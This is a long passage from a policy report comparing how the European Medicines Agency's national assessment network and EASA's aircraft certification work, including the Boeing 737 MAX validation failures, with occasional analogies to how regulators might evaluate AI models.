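A country's size explains only part of this. Ireland, with about five million people, earned more than Italy, which has more than ten times as many, and Malta earned more than Romania. The authorities that earn most for their size have presumably invested in assessors over many years, and EMA's selection criteria, which favour experienced teams, then help them win more work.

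The 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004 received 26 per cent of the payments for assessing new human medicines, slightly more than their share of the EU's population, but only 11 per cent of the annual fees. Annual fees largely reflect assessments that authorities won years ago, so the gap suggests that the newer members now do much more of the work than they used to. If they keep winning assessments at this rate, their share of annual fees should catch up, though one year's figures are not enough to establish a trend. The payments for new medicines were also spread unevenly among the 13 countries, with Poland and Croatia together earning 40 per cent of the group's total and Bulgaria and Cyprus earning nothing.

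### What small states contribute and what they take on trust

Some small states contribute a great deal, mostly by specialising. Lithuania's authorities earned €5.2 million in 2025, including €2.4 million for scientific advice to companies, and their total was about the same as Norway's. Iceland has about 400,000 people, and its committee members cannot vote, yet it earned €2.7 million, two thirds of it for scientific advice. Croatia earned as much as Denmark for assessing new human medicines.

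Scientific advice suits a small authority, because one good specialist can answer a question about trial design without a full team. But the rules of February 2025 in principle bar anyone who coordinated the advice on a product from becoming its rapporteur. A large authority can give the two jobs to different people, but a small one may have only one expert in the field and have to choose between the jobs.

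Other small states take part mainly by voting. Cyprus received €3,500 in 2025, for one rare-disease designation and a share of the work on requests companies make before applying. The authorities of Bulgaria and Luxembourg received no payment that year for assessing new human medicines. All three countries still have a seat on the main committee, with a vote equal to Germany's.

Even Germany has to trust other countries' assessments of most medicines. Usually at most two teams assess each medicine, so no authority can have examined more than a minority of the 104 human medicines that EMA recommended in 2025. But an authority with many assessors can ask one who knows the disease whether a report makes sense, and can compare the report with similar ones it has written. A country without such experts has to rely mostly on the reports, the discussion and the teams' reputations.

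Small authorities also have too few people for the meetings. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) list the same official as Malta's member on the main committee, the safety committee and the committee for advanced therapies, and as its alternate on the management board. On the committee for rare diseases, five seats were empty at the end of the year, including those of Bulgaria, Luxembourg and Slovenia. Ireland's was also empty, so even a busy authority can struggle to fill every seat.

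Membership gives every state, however small, a vote and access to the reports, but not the ability to assess medicines. States have gained that ability by building up a speciality or joining other countries' teams. A state that did neither has left nearly all of the scientific judgement to others. It may be content with that, since it gets every approved medicine without paying for assessors, but it risks being unable to tell when the others have made a mistake.

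### Moving Britain's medicines to other authorities

Before Britain left the EU, its rapporteurs and co-rapporteurs were responsible for about 370 authorised medicines. EMA had to find successors for them before the planned withdrawal date in March 2019. *Brexit*, a notice from the trade service GMP News, describes how EMA reassigned the medicines.

For medicines approved on a full application, and for biosimilars, the co-rapporteur, who already knew the data and had often written a report on them, took over from the British rapporteur. EMA capped these transfers at ten medicines for each national authority. Where the British member had been co-rapporteur, the peer reviewer took over, up to a limit of fifteen. On the safety committee the limit was five, and EMA took account of each authority's expertise and workload. It also tried to keep together medicines with the same active ingredient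 or from the same company.

The caps prevented a few large authorities from taking over most of the British work. They also limited how many unfamiliar medicines each authority had to learn at once, which was probably as important, since its assessors were also responsible for their own medicines.

EMA gave the British generics to the authorities of newer member states that had done few EMA assessments and wanted more. Generics raise fewer scientific questions because the original medicine has already supplied most of the evidence. Assessing them is a sensible way to learn the procedures, but it teaches assessors little about weighing a new drug's benefits against its harms. It also brings these authorities less income, since at 2025 rates the annual fee for a generic is about a quarter of the fee for a medicine with its own full data.

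EMA also promoted multinational teams to make up for the loss of British expertise. It had planned to extend them to authorised medicines in April 2017, but Citeline's *EMA Multinational Assessment Teams Move Into Post-Authorization After Delay* reported that it had to postpone the start. At first, only medicines that had a multinational team from the beginning qualified. EMA lifted that restriction in 2023, so a rapporteur can now bring in another country's specialists for any authorised medicine.

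The transfer was manageable because each medicine usually had a second team that knew it. If a leading AI institute left a shared evaluation, the others would need to have already worked on its models to take them over as quickly. If each model were assigned to only one institute to save money, no other institute would be ready to take it over.

### Shortages, delays and remedies

Rui Santos Ivo, the chair of EMA's management board, wrote of "shared pressures on resources, expertise and capacity" in the agency's latest annual report, as PharmTech (2026) reported. There is little direct evidence of how many assessors are missing. Under the guide to multinational teams, however, a rapporteur can form one after being appointed if the authority runs short of staff and the committee agrees to the new team. This rule suggests that authorities do not always have the people they promised.

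Part of the time it takes to approve a new medicine is spent waiting for companies. In 2025 a new medicine took 421 days on average from the start of the assessment to the Commission's decision, down from 434 the year before, according to EMA's *Chapter 2*, the statistical part of its online annual report. That year the clock stopped for an average of 159 days while companies prepared answers to the assessors' questions. If the two averages cover the same medicines, companies used more than a third of the time, and hiring more assessors would not shorten that part.

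Weak applications also take up assessors' time. Companies withdrew 20 applications in 2025 before the committee reached an opinion, usually because the data were insufficient. By then national teams may have spent months on them.

EMA has therefore tried to make companies better prepared and more punctual. Since September 2024 the committee has systematically scrutinised requests for longer pauses. The average pause in 2025 was 46 days below its 2022 peak, according to EMA's *Chapter 1* on the year's main achievements. Without two medicines whose long pauses were agreed under the earlier practice, the average would have been 147 days. EMA is also arranging joint meetings between companies, rapporteurs and agency staff before companies apply. A late application disrupts the plans of an authority that has set aside a team for it. Companies that move their submission date by more than 60 days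 now pay a charge, which EMA imposed 83 times in 2025.

EMA has also simplified its report templates to save assessors' time, and in mid-2025 it was developing an AI tool as part of this work. The teams can now write in the same document instead of exchanging drafts, which is faster, but two teams that see each other's drafts early may find it harder to reach independent judgements.

More training should eventually increase the supply of assessors. EMA and the national authorities run a joint training centre, which advertised 121 events in 2025. But only 11 authorities had opened their own courses to the rest of the network, which leaves much of the training that experienced authorities give their staff unavailable to the others.

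The most radical remedy is to use fewer assessors, as in the trial of single rapporteurs for simpler biosimilars, which will run until March 2027. Biosimilars made up 21 of the 98 new human applications for which EMA charged a fee in 2025, so even a partial switch to one team would free a noticeable number of people. EMA says the change will not lower the quality of assessment. It could check this by having a second team independently assess some applications and counting the problems the single rapporteur missed.

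## How the European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies an aircraft type

The medicines network can assess only as many products as national authorities have staff for. European regulators once assessed new aircraft in a similar way, using teams from several national authorities, but EU governments replaced that arrangement with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA now manages the assessment of each new European design and issues one certificate for the whole EU. National authorities still contribute specialists, usually under contract.

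### One team and many certificates

Before 1970, a manufacturer could face separate certification tests in every European country where it wanted to sell an aircraft. It might have to build a different version for each, which raised costs, as Learmount recalled in Flight International in 1999. National regulators formed a group in 1970 to agree common standards for airworthiness and maintenance. The group became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which by 1999 had 19 full members and 10 countries waiting to join.

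For large aircraft and turbine engines, the JAA assembled one team for each design. National authorities proposed specialists in fields such as structures, systems and flight testing, and the JAA judged their experience from their CVs before approving the team. Once the process ended with a recommendation, each state could issue its own type certificate without further checks, according to the textbook extract in GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*. For Boeing's 737-700, which American regulators certified in November 1997, the JAA made its recommendation, then individual countries awarded certificates, according to Aviation Week's *Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities recommends type validation of the next-generation 737-700*.

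EU aviation rules, in the text that Lexploria reproduces, divide certification into checking that a product meets the requirements and formally recognising this by issuing a certificate. JAA members shared the checking, but each state still issued its own certificates. In theory this was efficient, since states repeated only the last step.

The JAA had no legal authority, so its rules became law in a state only when that state adopted them. Klaus Koplin, the JAA's secretary general, told Learmount that many states were struggling to translate the rules into their own language and legal system without changing their meaning. EASA blames the resulting differences in interpretation for inefficient regulation and higher costs for industry.

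The European Commission made a further complaint when it proposed the new agency in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)595* (2000). After the JAA had agreed a rule, the EU had to put it through its own legislative process, where people who had lost an argument in the JAA could reopen it. Some JAA rules also conflicted with EU policy, so officials had to rewrite them without changing their effect on safety.

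The case for a central agency was mainly about legal force, speed and cost. The Commission did not claim that the joint teams had done poor technical work, and called the JAA's proposals "certainly satisfactory in terms of safety". The JAA's history is therefore good evidence that shared technical work needs to end in a shared legal decision, but it gives little reason to think that one central team assesses designs better than a team from several countries.

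### How an EU agency got the power to decide

Governments first tried to create the new body by treaty, so that JAA members outside the EU could join as equals. In July 1998 the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate. The draft convention let the organisation make binding rules and decisions, so it would have needed its own court to review them. Some states would have had to amend their constitutions. A Commission official told Learmount that the plan had "little chance of being implemented".

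*Regional aviation safety organisations* (Ratajczyk, 2014) reports that Germany argued for an EU body, while Britain continued to support the treaty because it was wary of moving more power to Brussels. The Council accepted the idea of an EU body in June 2000. The founding regulation followed in July 2002, EASA began work in September 2003, and the JAA closed in 2009.

To keep the agency within the Meroni limit on discretion, the Commission proposed that the European Parliament and the Council write broad safety requirements into law and that the agency judge whether a design met them. The agency would publish detailed specifications explaining how it would judge this. A manufacturer could prove safety in another way, but the agency would have to justify any departure from its own specifications. The Commission considered the decision on a certificate "a purely technical judgment", which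 an agency could therefore make itself.

The agency writes the specifications that are supposed to restrain it, which weakens the restraint. Ratajczyk notes that the specifications are formally non-binding but work much like law, because the agency turns them into a fixed list of requirements for each aircraft. The arrangement depends on engineers having agreed over decades what a safe wing or engine must withstand. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable specifications, so a regulator would find it harder to describe refusing a model as a purely technical decision.

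The agency's executive director, rather than a committee of member states, decides on type certificates. The Commission wanted one person to make these decisions free of "political interference or national considerations", and the director has since delegated some of these powers to senior certification staff. A company that disagreed could appeal to a specialised board before going to court. This process is much faster than a vote of the medicines committee, but it gives national experts no formal occasion to record dissent.

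### From the application to an agreed list of requirements

EASA divides type certification into five phases, described in its staff instructions, *Certification Process for TC, RTC, STC, Changes, Repairs, ETSO Authorizations* (2025). The phases often overlap, and the agency can combine them for small projects.

| Phase | What the manufacturer supplies | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Application | A general description of the design | Checks the company's capability and appoints a team |
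| I. Familiarisation | Detailed technical information | Draws up the initial list of requirements |
| II. Programme | A plan for proving that the design meets them | Accepts the plan and chooses what to check |
| III. Demonstration | Reports on analyses, inspections and tests | Checks the evidence it has chosen |
| IV. Closure | A declaration that the design complies | Settles open questions and issues the certificate |

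The agency assesses the company as well as the aircraft. An applicant normally needs a design organisation approval, which EASA grants after checking that the company has the right procedures, skills and resources, as explained in EASA's *From idea to the sky*. If a project goes beyond what the approval covers, the company must have the approval extended before it can get the certificate. Light aircraft, generally those of up to 1,200 kilograms, are an exception. Anyone may apply to certify one and show their competence through the project itself, according to EASA's *What is the certification process for a Type Certificate?*.

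A project certification manager then assembles a team of experts, grouped into panels for subjects such as flight, structures and aircraft systems. At a kick-off meeting, the manufacturer presents the design, including anything new and any feature that has proved dangerous on other aircraft. Panels then hold their own meetings to go into detail.

These meetings lead to the certification basis, the list of requirements that this design must meet. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the list starts from the rules in force on the date of the application, so a manufacturer does not usually have to redesign an aircraft when the general rules change. EASA can reopen the list if the design changes, if tests reveal a weakness, or if similar aircraft in service turn out to have a dangerous fault.

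When a design has a feature that EASA's general rules do not cover, the agency writes a special condition, an extra requirement for that project. In 2007 it was certifying a new class of very light jets under its rules for small aeroplanes. Those rules did not cover the jets' pressurised cabins, high-altitude flight or new engines and avionics, so the agency added special conditions (AIN, 2007). It was also working with American regulators on new general specifications for such aircraft.

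By 2023, EASA was also using special conditions in certification projects to apply its first guidance on AI systems that assist pilots and other users, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). Special conditions let a regulator act before it has enough experience to write a general rule. They work in aviation because most of a new aircraft resembles earlier ones. But a new general-purpose AI model can have abilities that nobody planned, so evaluators might need special conditions for nearly every model.

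EASA can adapt the list in two other ways. It can find that a design reaches the same level of safety by a different method (an equivalent safety finding), or it can accept a departure from one of its specifications (a deviation). It has a procedure for publishing these adaptations and consulting on them, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

### Choosing which evidence to check

The manufacturer next proposes a certification programme, which sets out how it will prove that the design meets each requirement, for instance by calculation, inspection or flight test. The agency must accept the programme and the methods of proof before the list of requirements becomes final.

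EASA decides how closely to examine each part of the evidence rather than rechecking all of it, and calls this its level of involvement. The manufacturer divides the programme into groups of related evidence and rates the risk of each by how likely the design is to fail a requirement unnoticed and how badly that failure could affect the aircraft. It also proposes which documents and tests the agency should see. EASA's experts review the ratings, set the level of involvement and notify the manufacturer.

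For changes to an existing aircraft, EASA's instructions list several considerations that bear on its involvement:

- how simple the change is and how closely it resembles earlier ones
- whether the design is well known
- how well the applicant has performed
- how likely the part is to fail

EASA may therefore do little checking of a familiar part from a company with a good record, but a new flight control system deserves much more, even from the same company. EASA can adjust its checks during the project as it learns how reliable the company's work is, and it has a set procedure for disagreements with the applicant.

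This saves a lot of work, but the manufacturer makes the first estimate of risk. A company that misunderstands its own new technology will tend to rate it as safer than it is, and will then propose that the regulator concentrate on other areas. The main protection is a review of each rating by experts who know the design. These experts need enough time and knowledge to challenge the rating, or the regulator will check only what the company thought worth checking. Relying on a company's past performance has a similar weakness, because the quality of its work can decline before its reputation does.

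EASA's experts concentrate on a sample of the evidence and leave the rest to the approved design organisation, whereas medicines assessors cover the whole application. Sampling suits aircraft because a single project can produce thousands of pieces of evidence, many about routine components.

### The Airbus A380 as an example

France's civil aviation authority began certifying the Airbus A380, the world's largest airliner, in 1998 under the JAA system. EASA became legally responsible for the work in 2003, although the certification team did not fully transfer to it until September 2004. The agency issued the certificate on 12 December 2006.

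Of the team's 42 specialists, 13 came from EASA and 29 from the French and British authorities. They and their colleagues held more than 800 meetings, worked through more than 1,500 certification documents and took part in several hundred hours of flight tests, according to AIN. National experts therefore still did most of the work on the first large European aircraft that the new agency certified, but they now worked for one authority, whose certificate was valid in 30 countries by mid-2007.

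The agency certified the A380 before it adopted its present instructions on the level of involvement, but the aircraft's full-scale evacuation test illustrates how they would apply. The 853 passengers and 20 crew had to leave within 90 seconds, and did so in 78. An evacuation on this scale was unusual, so experience with smaller aircraft was a poor guide to the result. A slow evacuation in a real fire could also kill hundreds of people. The likelihood and severity of a problem would both point to close involvement, and the agency would probably want to watch the test.

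Now suppose that Airbus has used the same cabin light fitting on several earlier aircraft without trouble. The chance of an unnoticed fault would be small and its consequences minor, so EASA could leave the evidence to Airbus's design organisation. The difficult cases lie between these two, such as a familiar component installed in a new place. Its good record is weak evidence of how it will interact with its new surroundings, so it would be a mistake to rate it on that record alone.

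EASA assessed the engines separately. It certified the Rolls-Royce Trent 900 in 2005, before it certified the aircraft, so the aircraft team could build on a finished assessment. In April 2007 it approved the alternative engine, made by Engine Alliance, through validation, in which EASA approves a foreign product after its own more limited review. Assessing parts separately lets regulators reuse work, provided that someone also examines how the parts behave together.

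### Tests, open questions and the certificate

In phase III the agency's experts read the reports they have selected, watch tests, audit the company and take part in test flights. The panels must tell one another what they learn. Before the flight panel makes a visit, for instance, the systems experts point out which changes need extra scrutiny, and the flight panel reports back afterwards. Without these exchanges, the electronics experts could miss a fault in the electronics that first appears as a confusing display in the cockpit.

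When its experts are satisfied with what they have checked, EASA notifies the company that it has no technical objection. The agency sometimes attends the first audits in an area to judge the competence of the company's own verification engineers, then leaves later audits to the company. National AI institutes could similarly repeat a few of the tests run by a developer's internal testers before trusting the others.

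The last phase of a large project usually begins about six months before the expected certificate. This phase is busy, and problems often appear late. In its instructions, the agency reminds experts to stay focused on safety while keeping the applicant's deadlines in mind. The agency can sort unresolved issues into three categories. Category A covers failures to meet a requirement, which prevent the agency from issuing a certificate. In category B, the design complies, perhaps with an operating limit, but the applicant must finish further work by a deadline. Category C covers remaining tasks, such as improving a model used in an analysis.

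A company can clear a category A problem by fixing the design. The agency can also impose a limitation that brings the aircraft into compliance, grant a deviation or make an equivalent safety finding. So every certified aircraft fully meets its list of requirements, but the agency may have adjusted that list near the end. This can be reasonable, since a written rule may fit a new design badly. However, the value of "fully compliant" then depends on how strictly the agency judges late requests for adjustments.

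Before the agency issues the certificate, each expert or panel gives the project manager a statement that it is satisfied with the evidence the agency chose to check. The company declares that the whole design complies and that it knows of no feature that could make the design unsafe. Under EASA's *Airworthiness of type design* (2024), the company must also declare that it is ready to meet its obligations after certification. The manager then signs off the project, an authorised official signs the certificate, and the agency publishes a data sheet with the main details of the design and its requirements.

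An aircraft built for an unusual purpose may be unable to meet every requirement. EASA can then issue a restricted type certificate with conditions that make up for the shortfall. It has done this for a crop-spraying aircraft and the Beluga, an Airbus transporter adapted for special cargo. Most restricted aircraft are not allowed to fly commercially and can carry only the people needed for the task. An AI regulator might similarly let a developer release a model to a small group of vetted users when it is not safe enough for the public, though tracing every use of a model is harder than tracking an aircraft.

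### What happens after certification

Continued airworthiness is the regulators' term for keeping an aircraft safe in service. The manufacturer must deal with faults that emerge, and EASA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that applies to every aircraft of a type. The agency certified the Falcon 7X, a Dassault Aviation business jet, in April 2007. In May 2011 it grounded the whole fleet while investigators looked into an incident that raised a question certification had not settled.

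Airworthiness directives are legally awkward because a measure that applies to all aircraft of a type looks more like a general rule than a single decision. Ratajczyk argues that they are compatible with Meroni, since the power comes from the member states and not from the EU institutions. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, states are responsible for the safety of aircraft designed on their territory. After the agency was created, the member states notified the UN's aviation organisation that EASA would act for them. Other scholars he cites find it hard to explain in EU law how an EU agency can exercise powers that come from states. AI has no equivalent of the Chicago Convention, so the same argument would be hard to make for an AI agency.

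Aircraft designs also change after certification. EASA treats a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or any other characteristic that matters for safety or the environment. All other changes are major. A company with a design organisation approval may be allowed to classify its own changes and approve the minor ones, while other companies need EASA to accept their classification.

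Whether a change is major depends on its effect, so a simple alteration, or one much like an earlier alteration, can still be major. The agency also guards against many small changes adding up. For noise, a single change to an aeroplane counts as harmful if it raises any certified noise level by more than 0.10 decibels. If the company tracks the combined effect of its changes under an approved procedure, the limit is 0.30 decibels in total, or less if the aircraft has a smaller margin left.

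This partly answers the question of when an update to an AI model is small enough to skip a full evaluation. Regulators could judge each version by how much its measured abilities differ from those of the last version they evaluated in full, however little work the update took. They would need tests precise enough to detect small differences, and current methods of drawing out a model's abilities are too variable to guarantee that.

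### What stays with the member states

Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 now governs EASA. The agency certifies designs, while national authorities issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, license pilots and supervise most airlines. The Commission defended this split in 2000 as a way to use states' existing expertise and keep regulators close to the people they regulate.

Article 67(1) of the regulation, quoted in EASA's *What does the Agency do?*, makes a certificate from EASA or a national authority valid in every member state "without further requirements or evaluation". Member states therefore rely on one another as well as on the agency. If one authority supervises an airline badly, passengers in other countries bear part of the risk. To limit this risk, EASA inspects how national authorities apply the common rules and reports to the Commission, which can take legal action against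 a state.

When an application arrives, EASA can keep the work in-house or allocate it to a national authority or a qualified entity, which is an organisation the agency has accredited to carry out technical tasks. Article 69 covers qualified entities, while national authorities work under partnership agreements with the agency. In 2024 EASA adopted separate decisions on how to allocate work to each group. Both must follow the same procedure as EASA's own staff, and EASA pays for their work through purchase orders.

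Unlike a medicines rapporteur, a French engineer working on such a contract carries out a task for EASA, which chooses who does the work and makes the decision. The agency therefore has more control over quality, but national authorities have less reason to feel that the result is theirs.

When the European Commission proposed the current regulation, it said that some national authorities had trouble maintaining and financing staff for certification and oversight. It proposed two remedies, which became part of the law. Authorities and the agency can pool inspectors, so that a country without a specialist can borrow one. A state can also transfer a responsibility to EASA.

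A state that borrows an inspector still makes the decision itself, so it needs at least one person who can understand the inspector's findings. Transferring its duties suits a state that has no such person, and makes clear who is responsible. But states that transfer their duties may stop training experts. EASA recruits from the same pool of experts and hires many of them under contract, so if many states did this, the agency could have more work and fewer specialists to do it.

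### Staff, fees and outsourced work

In 2000 the Commission expected the agency to need about 150 staff, with joint teams of national experts doing much of the certification at first. By 2007 it had more than 300. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) provides for 700 posts, 106 contract staff and 24 experts on secondment from national authorities. Much of this growth reflects new duties, since EASA now also covers airlines, pilots, aerodromes and air traffic management, so it is a poor guide to the cost of certifying designs alone.

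EASA expects to collect €171.3 million in fees and charges in 2026, two thirds of its €259.1 million budget. The EU contributes €45.2 million. Fee income was €135 million in 2024, and the planned increase follows a review of the agency's finances. A study group set up by EASA's management board recommended that fees should cover all costs, according to *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*, published by the airline association ERA. EASA explains that the Commission sets the rates, which prevents a manufacturer from bargaining over fees with the people who assess its aircraft.

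The agency spends more than half of its budget, €137 million, on its own staff. Outsourced certification and oversight had a budget of €26 million in 2026, according to a June decision of the management board (EASA, 2026). That is about 15 per cent of fee income, while the medicines agency passed 43 per cent of its fees to national authorities in 2025. The real difference is, if anything, larger, because EASA's figure also covers payments to qualified entities.

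The €26 million is spread over 3,500 contracts, an average of about €7,400 each, so most must be for small pieces of work. EASA pays for hours worked and costs incurred, whereas the medicines agency pays a fixed amount for each type of procedure. Hourly payment protects a national authority when a task turns out harder than expected and gives it no reason to rush, but it also gives it little reason to work efficiently. EASA learns the final bill only at the end of the year.

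In 2026 travel costs rose and EASA received more applications of some types, including those for flight simulators, than it had expected. The board added a reserve of €3.5 million from accumulated fees so that the work could continue. EASA had already tried committing money over several years, and starting with a low budget and topping it up, but found these methods ineffective or too laborious.

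## The Boeing 737 MAX and reliance on another authority's certificate

EASA examines European designs itself, but European airlines also fly aircraft that Boeing designs in the United States. EASA relies heavily on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to evaluate those aircraft, and the FAA relies on EASA for Airbus aircraft. EASA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in this way in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved an automatic flight-control function that neither regulator had properly understood.

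### How validation divides the work

FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* contains the working rules for the aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States. For a Boeing aircraft, the FAA examines the whole design. EASA issues a European certificate, but examines only selected parts of the design and trusts the FAA to check the rest against European requirements. For an Airbus aircraft, the roles are reversed.

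The two authorities have revised the procedures several times. Revision 5, from 2015, applied to the MAX. Revision 7 now applies, with an amendment that took effect on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. It provides three routes for an American design, depending on whether the FAA classes the design as basic.

| Route | Designs that take it | What EASA does |
|---|---|---|
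| Acceptance | Minor changes, and basic changes that leave the certificate as it is | Nothing |
| Streamlined validation | Basic changes that need a new or revised certificate | Checks that the application is complete and approves the change within 15 working days |
| Technical validation | Non-basic changes and new aircraft types | Examines selected areas |

The manufacturer proposes a classification and the FAA decides. A major change is non-basic if it meets any of ten criteria, which include new technology, a novel use of existing technology, a new special condition and a new method of proving compliance. Another criterion covers subjects on EASA's public list of particular concerns, known as safety emphasis items. EASA must work with the FAA's classification even if it has doubts. It can mark the case for a later audit, but an audit can reopen a certificate only if it reveals an unsafe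 condition or a breach of environmental rules.

For a non-basic change, EASA writes a work plan listing the areas it will examine, which must each meet one of the ten criteria. The FAA is supposed to challenge any others. Outside the listed areas, EASA gets a general introduction to the design and does no technical review. Even inside them, its experts need a written justification and their managers' approval to read a test report. EASA's pilots may fly the aircraft to get to know it, but not to repeat the FAA's checks. Both authorities record the hours they spend on validation, aiming to reduce them.

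These limits serve the agreement's purpose of keeping EASA from redoing the FAA's work. They also make EASA depend on the manufacturer and the FAA to tell it where to look. An application must describe every novel or unusual feature, but if the manufacturer leaves one out and the FAA does not notice, EASA is unlikely to find it.

### A new aircraft on a 1967 certificate

In June 2012 Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA to approve the first MAX model, the 737-8, as a change to the existing 737, which American regulators had first certified in 1967. The size and position of the MAX's larger engines affected how the aircraft handled. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down automatically by moving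 the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the aircraft needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stalls and pitch control, but remains stable without it.

When a manufacturer changes an existing design, the latest safety requirements apply to the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. Other parts need only meet the requirements that applied when they were new. Boeing could therefore keep an old style of cockpit alerting system, although the latest standard would have required a modern, centralised one.

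MCAS took its readings from a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had not altered the sensors and none of its changes affected them, so the regulators did not have to reassess them. This was a serious gap, because a faulty sensor could now move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from several countries, recommended that regulators also reassess any part that can affect a change. The regulators had relied on their own old certificate as well as on each other. An evaluator who tests only the new features of an updated AI model could similarly miss how they interact with the unchanged parts.

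The FAA commissioned the joint review in June 2019. Its 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including EASA, under an independent chair. They studied how the FAA had certified the flight controls and did not examine EASA's validation in the same depth.

### What the FAA left to Boeing

American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's staff to approve technical work on the agency's behalf. Boeing's authorised unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and covered the 747, 767, 777 and 787 as well as the 737.

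The FAA first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans for the MAX, and later handed over more. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but then delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The reviewers did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. EASA also leaves much of the evidence to approved design organisations. But a regulator must know enough to supervise the work it delegates, and some of the FAA's engineers had little experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who made decisions for the FAA. These engineers had to try to resolve problems within the company before taking them to the regulator.

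The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher. Its report blamed faulty technical assumptions and a lack of openness at Boeing, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it reflects one party's view, but it agrees with the joint review that oversight was weak.

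### How MCAS escaped attention

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to reflect this. The information the FAA did receive was scattered across revised versions of older 737 documents and went to groups that had little contact with one another. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but they could not tell from the documents what sensor readings it used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

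Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of its analysis of what could go wrong, too late to influence the design. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot operating manual during certification, so the FAA board that judged training needs did not fully understand the function.

Two of Boeing's assumptions made MCAS appear safer than it was. First, following FAA guidance for test flights, Boeing assumed that a pilot would notice a fault within one second and respond correctly three seconds later. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The joint review found no studies to support these reaction times, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much slower reactions, even to events the pilots were expecting. Second, Boeing treated the fault as a single movement,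 but MCAS could reset and push the nose down again. The FAA (2021) later put these repeated commands second on its list of safety issues, after the dependence on a single sensor.

The other assumption concerned the probability of a dangerous MCAS failure, which the safety target limited to one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance that the system would fail by the chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, which it put at one in a thousand. The system could therefore meet the target with a failure probability of one in ten thousand. The reviewers believed that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation.

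EASA's team concentrated on the novelties pointed out to it, differences between American and European rules, and new problems of proving compliance. It looked closely at the engine installation, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the new cockpit displays. It also examined cybersecurity, wiring rules and the procedures for unreliable airspeed readings. EASA later wrote that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to it as either novel or critical.

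This is EASA's account of its own work, and the agency has a reason to stress what others did not tell it. But the joint review indirectly supports the account, because if the FAA's specialists did not clearly understand MCAS, the FAA could hardly have explained it clearly to EASA.

Under the agreement, EASA also recognises the FAA's system of delegation. A Boeing engineer's judgement could therefore become an FAA finding and then support a European certificate without anyone outside Boeing examining the evidence. A government that relied on another country's AI institute would face the same risk if that institute had accepted the developer's own test results.

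### Two crashes and Europe's separate review

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators soon found that an angle-of-attack sensor had given false readings. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond. EASA adopted the order the same day, and the 737 MAX kept flying.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Shortly after the aircraft left the ground, its left angle-of-attack sensor showed 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. The preliminary report recorded four automatic nose-down commands. The crew followed the checklist and switched off the electric control of the stabiliser, but could not move it with the manual wheel.

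China stopped its airlines from flying the 737-8 the next day. On 12 March EASA suspended all flights of the 737-8 and the similar 737-9 in Europe, including those by foreign airlines, because the two accidents looked so alike. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. EASA had kept the power to act without the FAA, but had chosen to follow it after the Lion Air crash.

EASA set four conditions for lifting the ban, which AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* lists:

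- Investigators understood both accidents sufficiently.
- EASA had approved Boeing's design changes and made them mandatory.
- EASA had completed its own wider review of the design.
- Pilots had received adequate training.

About 20 EASA experts worked on the case for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). If all of them had worked on it full-time, that would be about 33 person-years. The review covered the flight controls and the systems connected to them, such as the displays and autopilot, so examining the whole aircraft would have taken much more work.

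EASA found problems beyond the fault in MCAS. Damage to a single bundle of wires could also have moved the stabiliser without a command, because Boeing had not separated the wiring as the rules required. EASA's pilots tested combinations of failures in Boeing's simulator, and some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor would eventually require the crew to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which gave pilots too much to do at once. EASA also reviewed Boeing's hazard assessments for six systems and found no unsafe condition, but the quality of the assessments made it doubt that Boeing was following accepted safety practice.

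In its review, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one failure case, because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to the simulator.

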